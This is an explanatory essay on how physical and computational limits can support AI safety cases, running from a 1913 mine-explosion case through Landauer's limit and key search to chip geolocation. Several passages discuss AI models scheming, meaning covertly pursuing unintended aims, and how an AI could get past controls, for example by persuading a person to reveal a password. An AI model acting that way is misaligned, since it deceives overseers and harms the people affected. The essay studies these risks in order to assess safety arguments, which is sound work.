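# Which physical and computational limits can support an AI safety case

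## What a safety case is and what a limit contributes to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to military aircraft, cars, offshore installations and healthcare. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took it up much later. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies.

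Some safety arguments rest on a limit. An AI company might argue that a thief could not copy its model because the outgoing network link is too slow, or that a model poses no danger because it fails at a task the danger requires. These arguments are attractive because they don't require knowing what the AI system or the thief intends. But the limit has to restrict whatever does the damage, and a limit that looks relevant may not do that.

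### Claim, evidence and warrant in a coal mine

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence establishes trustworthy facts, as a set of test results does. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Two more terms help find where a case is weak. The warrant is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. When the evidence is a limit, the warrant is the step from "this quantity is limited" to "this harm cannot happen". A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a warrant.

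For example, British coal miners before the First World War signalled by touching two bare wires together to ring an electric bell, and a spark could jump when the wires parted. In October 1913, an explosion at Senghenydd colliery in South Wales killed 439 miners and a rescuer. The official inquiry considered whether such a spark had lit the firedamp, the methane-rich gas that coal seams give off, but it never settled the cause.

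In May 1914 The Colliery Guardian, a mining trade paper, reported an argument from the owners and managers that has the parts of a safety case. The claim was that the signalling apparatus would not ignite firedamp because its sparks were too weak. The evidence included testimony that the battery had never exceeded 9 volts, when the law allowed 25. It also included tests at a rescue station in which a knife edge, rubbed along two signal wires, ignited gas at 13½ volts but not below. The warrant was that a low battery voltage means a harmless spark.

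*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they challenge, and people raised every type about the mine bell. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. One witness measured more than 10 volts by another method, according to The Colliery Guardian's report of the hearings in February 1914, and the government's electrical inspector of mines, Robert Nelson, warned that readings taken after the explosion might not show the battery's output before it.

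A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. In laboratory tests that The Colliery Guardian printed in May 1914, the Senghenydd type of bell ignited gas at only 4.5 volts when the circuit had no resistance beyond the bell's own 10 ohms. Long signal wires add resistance, and with another 30 ohms, ignition required 16.5 volts. The tests were therefore evidence against the general claim, but they did not prove that the battery at Senghenydd ignited the gas there.

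The undercutting defeater, which challenges the inference, came with a Home Office report two years later. A bell contains a coil, which produces a brief voltage when its current stops suddenly, and that voltage can be many times the battery's. *Electric Signalling in Mines* (The Colliery Guardian, 1916) reports that R. V. Wheeler and W. M. Thornton varied the coil's inductance, which measures this effect, from 0.27 to 2 henries. The current needed for ignition fell from 0.82 to 0.09 amperes, while the product of inductance and current stayed close to 0.2. When the circuit broke quickly, igniting power depended on that product; when it broke slowly, igniting power depended on the stored energy, which is half the inductance times the current squared. Battery voltage alone determined neither quantity. Some ordinary bells were unsafe at 3 or 4 volts, while others, fitted with devices to prevent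 sparking, were safe at 25. Wheeler and Thornton therefore saw no gain in safety from lowering the legal maximum to 15 volts (The Colliery Guardian, 1916).

Under the procedure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a reviewer who upholds a single defeater marks the affected step as unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, not just agree with the claim. The knife-edge tests did this badly. At the lowest igniting voltage, the gas took 30 or 40 attempts to ignite when the laboratory made contacts by hand, but only one or two when a machine made them. A short test by hand could easily have shown no ignition at a dangerous voltage, the same result as at a safe one.

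### Where limits enter arguments about AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments for the safety of AI systems into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access. A trustworthiness argument is that the system will reliably behave as intended, even if it could cause the outcome. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers.

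Limits mainly support inability and control arguments. In an inability argument, the limit is in the AI system itself. In the standard version, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists ways to cause the harm and designs simpler "proxy tasks" that any such attempt would require. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained to succeed at them. Outside reviewers have found serious gaps in one published example. In a control argument, the limit is in the system's surroundings, such as a cable or an isolated computer.

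Arguments from trustworthiness and deference depend on how an AI system behaves, but they also rely on assumptions about its setting. In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, developers must justify these assumptions before they analyse the system's behaviour. One such assumption is that outsiders cannot steal the model weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy. A limit on outgoing data could support that assumption whichever kind of argument the developers then make.

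Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability and to move towards other kinds of argument as AI grows more capable. An argument that a model cannot yet do something holds only until the model can do it. By contrast, a cable's maximum data rate does not rise when the model connected to it improves, though a more capable model may find a way to send data that avoids the cable.

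### Five kinds of limit

Limits differ in what stands behind them, and so in what would make them fail.

| Kind | Meaning | Everyday example | How it can let a safety case down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard physical limit | Follows from established physics; no technology can exceed it within its stated conditions | A tonne of water falling 100 metres gives up about 981 kilojoules, and no turbine can get more from the fall | The stated conditions do not match the situation |
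| Mathematical bound | A theorem about a stated model of a system | Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed at most 3 times in 10,000 | The model is wrong: many people choose a birthday |
| Engineered cap | A built device imposes it, and it holds only while the device works and nobody can bypass it | A fuse limits the current through a plug | The device breaks, or current takes another path |
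| Hardness assumption | The unproved belief that no practical method exists for solving a given mathematical problem | Many secure websites rely on the difficulty of finding the two large primes behind a given product | Someone finds a method |
| Capability estimate | A judgement, from tests or trends, of what a system or an adversary can do | A teacher sees a child fail to swim a length and keeps the child out of deep water | The child was not trying, or has since had lessons |

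The order runs from physics to judgement, but it does not rank usefulness. A well-tested fuse protects a house better than a law of physics that caps the current far above the level that could start a fire. Most real arguments also mix the kinds. The safety argument for a modern mine radio uses resistors to cap the current, circuit theory to convert that current into energy, and laboratory tests to find the energy at which gas ignites, and it fails if any of these parts fails.

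### Four questions to ask of any limit

To judge what a limit contributes to a safety case, we can ask which quantity it bounds, whether it holds for the equipment as built, whether bounding that quantity prevents the harm, and how large the margin is between the limit and the level at which harm becomes possible. The 25-volt rule failed on the first question because it bounded voltage, when current and inductance mattered. Its modern successor, intrinsic safety, does much better. In *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, Homce, Waynert and colleagues describe circuits designed so that no spark or hot part can supply enough energy to ignite an explosive atmosphere, in normal operation or after a fault.

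The words "after a fault" cover faults in the equipment as built. In 1914 Nelson raised the possibility of a defective bell or a breakdown that would send a heavier current through it. Today's strictest standards require evaluators to assume up to two simultaneous faults, in the combination that gives the highest voltage or current, and ignition must still be impossible. Calder, Snyder and Burr explain the procedure in *An Evaluation of the Relative Safety of U.S. Mining Explosion-Protected Equipment* (2017).

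Even a perfect limit on a device's energy covers only ignition by that device. At Senghenydd, the chief inspector of mines could not rule out sparks from falling rock as the source of ignition. Calder and colleagues note that American rules also allow large battery boxes in gassy mines, although methane can enter the boxes freely and a loose terminal could ignite it. Whether a limit prevents the harm therefore depends on how the claim describes the harm. A limit on a radio's energy can support the claim that the radio will not ignite the gas, but it cannot by itself support the much broader claim that the mine will not explode.

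Nelson called the margin between 9 and 13½ volts "altogether inadequate". Modern standards multiply the circuit's energy by a safety factor before checking for ignition. With no fault or one fault, the international standard uses 2.25 and the American mining criteria use 1.5; with two faults, both use 1, which adds no margin. A margin means little until someone has expressed it in terms of the harm. In an example at 10 volts, Calder and colleagues found that lowering the factor from 2.25 to 1.5 raises the permitted capacitance, a measure of how much charge a circuit can store, from roughly 100 microfarads to roughly 1,500. Because the ignition curve is not a straight line, a 1.5-fold change in the safety factor changes the permitted capacitance roughly 15-fold.

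Calder and colleagues could not trace the original data behind most of these criteria, which committees had settled forty or fifty years earlier. The criteria now rest largely on their safety record. Homce and colleagues examined safety histories in the United States, Australia and South Africa and judged both sets of standards effective. AI developers have no such record, so their safety cases depend more on the argument itself.

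### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much weight an argument can bear is the subject of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters is then

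P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Say the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both unknowns and arrive at just over one in a million.

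In this formula, an argument that a hard physical limit makes an event impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, but the risk in the example stays at one in 100,000. Strengthening the limit cannot reduce the risk further. That requires either a better reason to believe that the argument is sound or a second defence that keeps the harm unlikely if the argument is unsound.

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues split it into its theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model was wrong in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A calculation was wrong when a Mars spacecraft was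 lost because imperial and metric units were confused. The 25-volt rule also had a flawed model. The theory of electricity needed no revision, but the rule's implicit picture of the circuit left out the coil. Arguments from physical limits are also most vulnerable to flaws in the model, since the physics is seldom wrong but can be misapplied to a particular machine. Later attacks on quantum key distribution exploited such a mismatch between the proof and the device.

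One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how often papers have serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical retractions which suggests that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Their main case is particle colliders. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument had overestimated how strongly the Earth's survival so far counts as evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe the alternative.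 Their corrected bound was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs P(X|not A) as well as the chance of a flaw.

Later estimates were much lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable, so the number applies only if the physicists have made no mistake.

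Doubt about an argument could lower the true risk as easily as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Some chance of error always remains, so one could object that the method can never be satisfied, but independent arguments reduce that chance. If two arguments would each suffice alone, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the example's total falls to about one in 100 million. Arguments that share a theory, or a mistaken picture of the equipment, reduce the chance of error much less.

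The method may also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it. A related worry, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that a large enough imagined harm would decide the matter however unlikely it was. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this hardly applies to AI, where people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny.

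A harder problem is that nobody knows P(X|not A), as Ord and colleagues acknowledge for the Large Hadron Collider. If the 1% in the example were replaced with 0.01%, the answer would drop a hundredfold, though nobody would have learned anything. The result is therefore a poor measure of risk, and is better used to check whether an argument is good enough for its purpose. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. An argument with a 10% chance of being flawed would contribute only 0.1% if a flaw led to catastrophe one time in a hundred. The same argument would be useless for a threshold of one in a million. Clymer and colleagues call for lower thresholds for worse outcomes, so arguments need to be better when the stakes are higher.

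### What safety engineers criticised in 2026

Specialists in conventional safety cases examined AI safety cases in 2026, and much of what they found concerned missing or weak warrants. Feakins and colleagues cite a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. More broadly, they object that AI developers mostly assemble a safety case when they want to release a finished model, whereas in aviation or nuclear power it develops with the system, from design to decommissioning. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of how engineers designed it, not merely because it did not crash in testing. They warn of "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made, though they also credit the AI work with rigorous testing methods.

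*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., April 2026) gives a more detailed criticism. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They found no definition of "severe harm" and no statement of whether the argument covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. The argument relied on the claim that causing such harm would require a model to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation. The reviewers countered with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four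 million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two examples. Its estimated cost in Britain alone was $2 billion or more, while Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the accidents show that a single change through a privileged channel can do enormous damage, which is enough to require a defence of the warrant. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They rated the test results as moderate support for the claim that the model failed DeepMind's particular tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. In their view, tests of outward behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes.

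The critics disagree on the remedy. Clymer and colleagues proposed that independent experts write a "risk case", arguing that a system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities in established industries, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered risk cases and rejected them. But Barrett's team wrote three similar counter-cases and recommends them for finding new defeaters, which supports the proposal at least as a tool for review.

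AI also makes it harder to assume, as older safety cases did, that a system will stay as its engineers specified it. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that a company building on another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice. This reopens the question of whether a limit holds for the equipment as built.

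*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues in August 2026, argues that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. It recommends that writers identify each deliberate simplification and show that it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. It also recommends that reviewers check whether a case holds together only because its writers drew the system's boundary too narrowly, as happened with the 25-volt rule, whose boundary included the battery but not the bell. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that they could apply the method to two scenarios, but they have not yet tried out their tests of whether a decision-maker really understands a case.

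## The minimum energy of computing, applied to code-breaking and to AI progress

A computer must give off heat when it erases information, and physics sets a minimum amount for each bit. Cryptographers have used this minimum to argue that nobody could ever guess a long encryption key, and AI researchers have used it to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. It supports the argument about long keys fairly well, but it is a poor basis for arguments about AI.

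### Why erasing a bit releases heat

The limit comes from *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, a 1961 paper by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. Landauer pictured a bit as a particle that can rest in either of two hollows, with the left meaning 0 and the right meaning 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle in the right-hand hollow, wherever it started. If we know it is on the left, we can push it over the hump and slow it down on the other side, recovering all the energy we used. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push works for both starting positions, because the laws of mechanics also work in reverse, and a particle with one starting position would then have to end up in two different places. Erasure therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

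To find out how much heat, Landauer counted states. The entropy of a system is

S = k ln W

where W is the number of physical states the system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible states as a bit that is certainly 1. Erasing it halves W and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature T this means absorbing heat of at least

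Q = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Q is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Landauer did not claim that any device could reach this minimum energy.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be recovered from the output. An AND gate loses information when it outputs 0, because three of its four possible pairs of inputs give that output.

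### The energy needed to try every key

AES, the most widely used modern cipher, encrypts data with a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker with no better method has to try one key after another. If each guess erased one bit at room temperature, trying all 2<sup>256</sup> keys would release at least 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules, the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

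The cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a well-known version of this argument in a 1996 textbook, and *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) reprints it. In it, the attacker's computer runs at 3.2 kelvin, his figure for the temperature of empty space, because running any colder would take extra energy for a heat pump. At that temperature, a year of the Sun's output could power a counter through 2<sup>187</sup> values. A typical supernova, leaving out its neutrinos, could power it through 2<sup>219</sup>, which is 37 doublings short of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible 256-bit keys. Schneier concluded that brute-force attacks on such keys will be infeasible "until computers are built from something other than matter".

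Shorter keys have no such protection. Trying all 2<sup>128</sup> keys takes at least 10<sup>18</sup> joules, under 0.2% of the energy the world uses in a year. This assumes that each guess erases only one bit, which understates the energy an attacker would need. According to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026), the US standards agency NIST estimates that an exhaustive search of AES-128 takes 2<sup>143</sup> conventional logic gates, or about 33,000 gates per key. If every gate erased one bit, the minimum would rise to about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, or some fifty years of world energy use. The sunlight reaching the Earth supplies that much energy in about two days.

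The inefficiency of real machines protects a 128-bit key. *Universal security* (Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, 2013) expresses the energy needed to break codes as the volume of water it could bring to the boil. It starts from the factoring of a 768-bit number in 2009, which used about half a million kilowatt-hours, enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools to the boil.

| Key length | Physical minimum, at one erased bit per guess | Real machines, as Lenstra and colleagues estimated |
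|---|---|---|
| 65 bits | 0.1 joules: lifts an apple 10 centimetres | Boils an Olympic swimming pool |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>18</sup> joules: under 0.2% of yearly world energy use | Boils all the water on Earth 16,000 times |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules: 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years of the Sun's output | Uses the mass-energy of the observable universe |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight trillion. More recently, *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, an Ars Technica article of April 2026, estimated that trying every 128-bit key with all the world's Bitcoin mining equipment would take about 9 billion years. This is very good protection, but the figure depends on an estimate of what attackers' machines can do, and better machines will shorten the time.

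### Computing without erasing

The energy argument also assumes that a search has to erase bits. Landauer believed that any useful computer must do so. He reasoned that a machine that never erased anything would fill up with intermediate results, and that preparing enough blank memory beforehand would take about as many erasures as it saved.

His IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that this was wrong. Bennett's computer keeps a record of every step, copies the answer into a blank part of memory, and then runs the computation backwards. This undoes the record and returns the working memory to its original state without erasing anything. Copying is reversible too, because if y starts at zero, adding x to y makes a copy and subtracting x from y removes it. According to *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003), programmers can convert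 any deterministic computation to this form if it may keep a copy of its input, and the new version need not take much more time or memory. The energy lost per step can then approach zero as the machine runs more slowly.

Key search suits this method well. Adding one to a counter loses no information, because subtracting one recovers the previous value. A reversible machine could test a key, run the test backwards to clear its working memory, and move on to the next, recording only the key that worked. The 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules are therefore a minimum only for machines that erase a bit per guess. Goldberg (2001), a cryptographer, raised this objection to Schneier's argument on a mailing list.

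Landauer's limit on erasure has held up against criticism. Some critics described devices that seemed to reset a memory without using energy, but Bennett found a hidden erasure in each. In one, a machine took a measurement, ran one of two programs depending on the result, and then returned to the same first instruction in either case. That return merged two different histories into one state, which loses information just as erasing a bit does.

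In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote that the first answers about the physical limits of computing had all been misleading. In the 1950s people assumed that every logical step must dissipate about kT of energy. Landauer argued in an earlier paper that only discarding information requires this, and Bennett then showed that computers need not discard information. Landauer admitted that he neither believed nor understood Bennett's idea at first and took some months to accept it. The experts' mistake was in their model of a computer, since the laws of thermodynamics had not changed.

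Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, drew about 30% less energy in August 2025 than a conventional chip doing the same computation. Changing voltages gradually lets the chip recover some of the energy but also makes it slow. A saving of 30% hardly matters against a gap of eight trillion, but it shows that avoiding erasure can be done in real hardware.

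A 256-bit key is still safe from exhaustive search, because reversible computing reduces the energy used, not the number of steps. If each of the roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms in the Earth were a computer testing a billion keys a second, trying every key would take about 37 billion years. But this second argument rests on a guess about speed, not a law of physics. Bremermann's limit, a proposed maximum derived from quantum theory and the equivalence of mass and energy, would allow a computer with the Earth's mass to perform about 10<sup>75</sup> operations a second. At one operation per key, it would try every key in under three minutes. The case for 256-bit keys is overwhelming in practice, but it depends on some assumption about what anyone could build.

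### Searching with a quantum computer

Grover's algorithm, a method for quantum computers, finds one right answer among N possibilities in about (π/4)√N steps instead of up to N. For a 256-bit key that is roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps, so if each step erases one bit, the minimum energy falls from 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules to about 10<sup>18</sup> joules. Even that isn't a true minimum, because the basic operations of a quantum computer are reversible and so don't have to erase bits.

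The time the search takes protects the key instead. The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, and Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that an attacker with many machines can do no better than give each a share of the keys to search. A million machines would finish an ordinary search a million times sooner than one machine, but they finish only a thousand times sooner with Grover's algorithm, because each machine's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys in its share.

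In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (April 2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda worked out what this means for a 128-bit key. He assumed a perfect quantum computer that performs one gate per microsecond and a highly optimised circuit in which each guess requires 232 gates in sequence. A single machine would then need about 100 million years. Finishing within a decade would require a speedup of about ten million times, and the number of machines needed grows roughly with the square of the speedup. Valsorda calculated that it would take 140 trillion machines, all running without a fault for ten years.

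Better engineering has already lowered these numbers and could lower them further. NIST first put the number of quantum gates for AES-128 at 2<sup>170</sup> divided by the longest sequence of gates a machine can run. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* notes that later circuits cut the 2<sup>170</sup> to about 2<sup>157</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about 8,000. Valsorda expects little further improvement, because the design of the AES circuit accounts for only 17 of the 104.5 doublings in the total computation. The protection rests on Zalka's theorem, which is a proven mathematical bound, and on an estimate of how fast and cheap quantum gates will become. That estimate would have to be wrong by a huge factor to matter.

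NIST's reassurance about AES depends on nobody finding a new weakness in the cipher. All these figures are for exhaustive search, and better mathematics has broken many ciphers without it. For example, Lenstra and colleagues helped to factor a 768-bit number with around 2<sup>376</sup> candidate prime factors. Trying each candidate at Landauer's limit would have taken far more energy than the observable universe contains, but the factoring took a year on about 2,000 processor cores because the method didn't try them one by one. An energy limit can therefore support the claim that nobody will find a key by exhaustive search, but showing that nobody will read the message also requires evidence about the cipher, the random numbers behind the key and the people who hold it.

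### How far AI is from its physical limits

Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has estimated how much further AI could progress before physics stopped it. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures this progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. The note estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and better chips about 6, so together they could multiply effective compute by 10<sup>18</sup>. Building more chips could add another 5 using energy captured on Earth, and a further 9 using all the Sun's output.

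Only the chip estimate uses Landauer's limit. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bit erasures. Forethought assumes about 10 erasures per FLOP, a single arithmetic operation of the kind used in AI training. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10<sup>13</sup>, so efficiency could rise by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the ceiling. Chips of the present type could improve by only about 2 orders of magnitude.

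This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If a practical circuit erased 1,000 bits per FLOP, the room for improvement would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The need for reliability could also reduce it. In Landauer's model of a simple switch, a device that gives off energy E per operation ends up in the wrong state with a probability of about e<sup>-E/kT</sup>. At the minimum of kT ln 2, that probability is one half. An error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> would take about 35 kT, or fifty times the minimum. Reversible computing, however, could remove the limit altogether.

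The software estimate is a judgement based on comparison with the human brain, rather than a limit derived from thermodynamics. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and assumes, from the trend since GPT-2, that training the then-future GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup>. If the two were equally useful per operation, software would have 5 orders of magnitude to gain before it learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method, which brings the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

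Even if the estimates are right, nothing suggests that AI becomes dangerous only after another factor of 10<sup>18</sup>. The human brain is evidence against this, because it runs on about 20 watts. Physics evidently permits human-level intelligence at that power, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. The limits rule out simple models in which AI improves itself until its ability becomes infinite, but a process that stops at a million times today's level could do all its damage before reaching that level.

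Some writers have used thermodynamics to make a narrower, stronger argument against the scenario in which an AI rewrites itself overnight and becomes vastly more capable on the same hardware. No program can make a chip more energy-efficient than its circuits allow, and new chips take time to design and manufacture. Critics reply that the AI could use better algorithms, which thermodynamics does not restrict, or acquire more chips. The argument then depends on claims about how much algorithms can improve and how quickly factories can expand. Both claims may be true, but Landauer's limit does not support either. Better algorithms would also weaken any rule based on a fixed amount of training computation.

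### The cost of simulating matter

Other limits on computation might constrain even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In some disaster scenarios, such an AI designs a new weapon or microscopic machine entirely by calculation, and the design works the first time. Sceptics of these scenarios point out that knowing the laws of physics is very different from being able to calculate with them.

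The difficulty is that electrons interact, so an exact quantum description has to cover every combination of positions they could occupy. With N electrons and K grid points in each of three dimensions, it needs about K<sup>3N</sup> numbers. For the 28 electrons in a small unit of salt crystal, with a coarse grid of 10 points in each dimension, that is 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

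Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take longer to compute. For example, they use them to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. A fast method, the local density approximation, often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, still misses by around 10% for some simple materials, and its computing time grows with the fourth power. If the faster method took a minute for 100 electrons, it would take about two years for 10,000. If GW took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take about 19,000 years for 10,000.

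If an AI faces energy requirements like these, it has to run experiments. Experiments take time and laboratories, sometimes go wrong, and give people a chance to notice what the AI is doing.

The exact calculation may not be necessary, though. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from known structures instead of solving the underlying equations, and it far outperformed earlier methods. Sceptics answer that proteins are a favourable case, since evolution selected them to fold reliably and simpler physics describes them fairly well. But we can't tell how good an approximation can be from how much computation an exact solution takes, and a design may need only a rough answer. Quantum computers could also greatly reduce the computation needed for some of these simulations.

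A more basic objection is that an adversary may not need the simulation. Lethal toxins, guns and computer viruses already exist. Suppose someone argues that an AI could not deduce a password from a conversation with the password's owner, because it would have to model the owner's brain. Even if the argument is correct, the AI could still look for a flaw in the login software or persuade someone to reveal the password. To rule out a harm because a simulation is infeasible, a safety case would have to show that every serious route to the harm depends on that simulation, and nobody has a complete list of routes.

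The argument can still help for one specific route. If a certain kind of weapon cannot work without repeated physical trials, then laboratories, suppliers and regulators know what to watch for. This is an argument for control, which works only if somebody is watching and the trials are large enough to detect.

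## Using the speed of light to check where an AI chip is

Present chips use millions of times more energy than Landauer's limit, but ordinary network traffic travels at close to the speed of light. A signal needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometres and back, which any computer can measure. Some American legislators want to use this travel time to check whether AI chips are still in the countries where their buyers are allowed to keep them.

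The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers still took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Visiting the buyer does not always reveal smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, stood in for servers that had already gone to China. Such replicas could not answer a cryptographic challenge.

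### How a timed reply limits distance

Advanced AI chips hold a secret key that lets them prove their identity, a process called attestation. To check a chip's location, a trusted server, or landmark, at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.

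Suppose the chip is at distance d. Neither message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second (c), so each takes at least d/c. If signing takes a time p, the total time t is at least 2d/c + p. Rearranging gives

d ≤ c(t − p)/2 ≤ ct/2

The server doesn't need to know p, because ignoring it only makes the limit looser. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the responder is within 1,500 kilometres of the server (300,000 × 0.01 / 2). The number has to be unpredictable, since somebody far away who knew it in advance could send the signature early.

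The idea comes from *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993) by the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum. They wanted a computer at a building's entrance to confirm that the person identifying themselves was within a few metres, and that nobody was relaying messages from a genuine keyholder elsewhere. Light travels three metres and back in 20 nanoseconds, far less time than it takes to compute a signature. Brands and Chaum timed only an exchange of single bits, which the person's device could answer almost instantly, and left the signature until afterwards. A cheat who guesses the bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 in a row right. Chip checks can be much less precise, so the signature can be part of the timed exchange. If the chip takes a millisecond to sign, the upper limit on its distance grows by only 150 kilometres.

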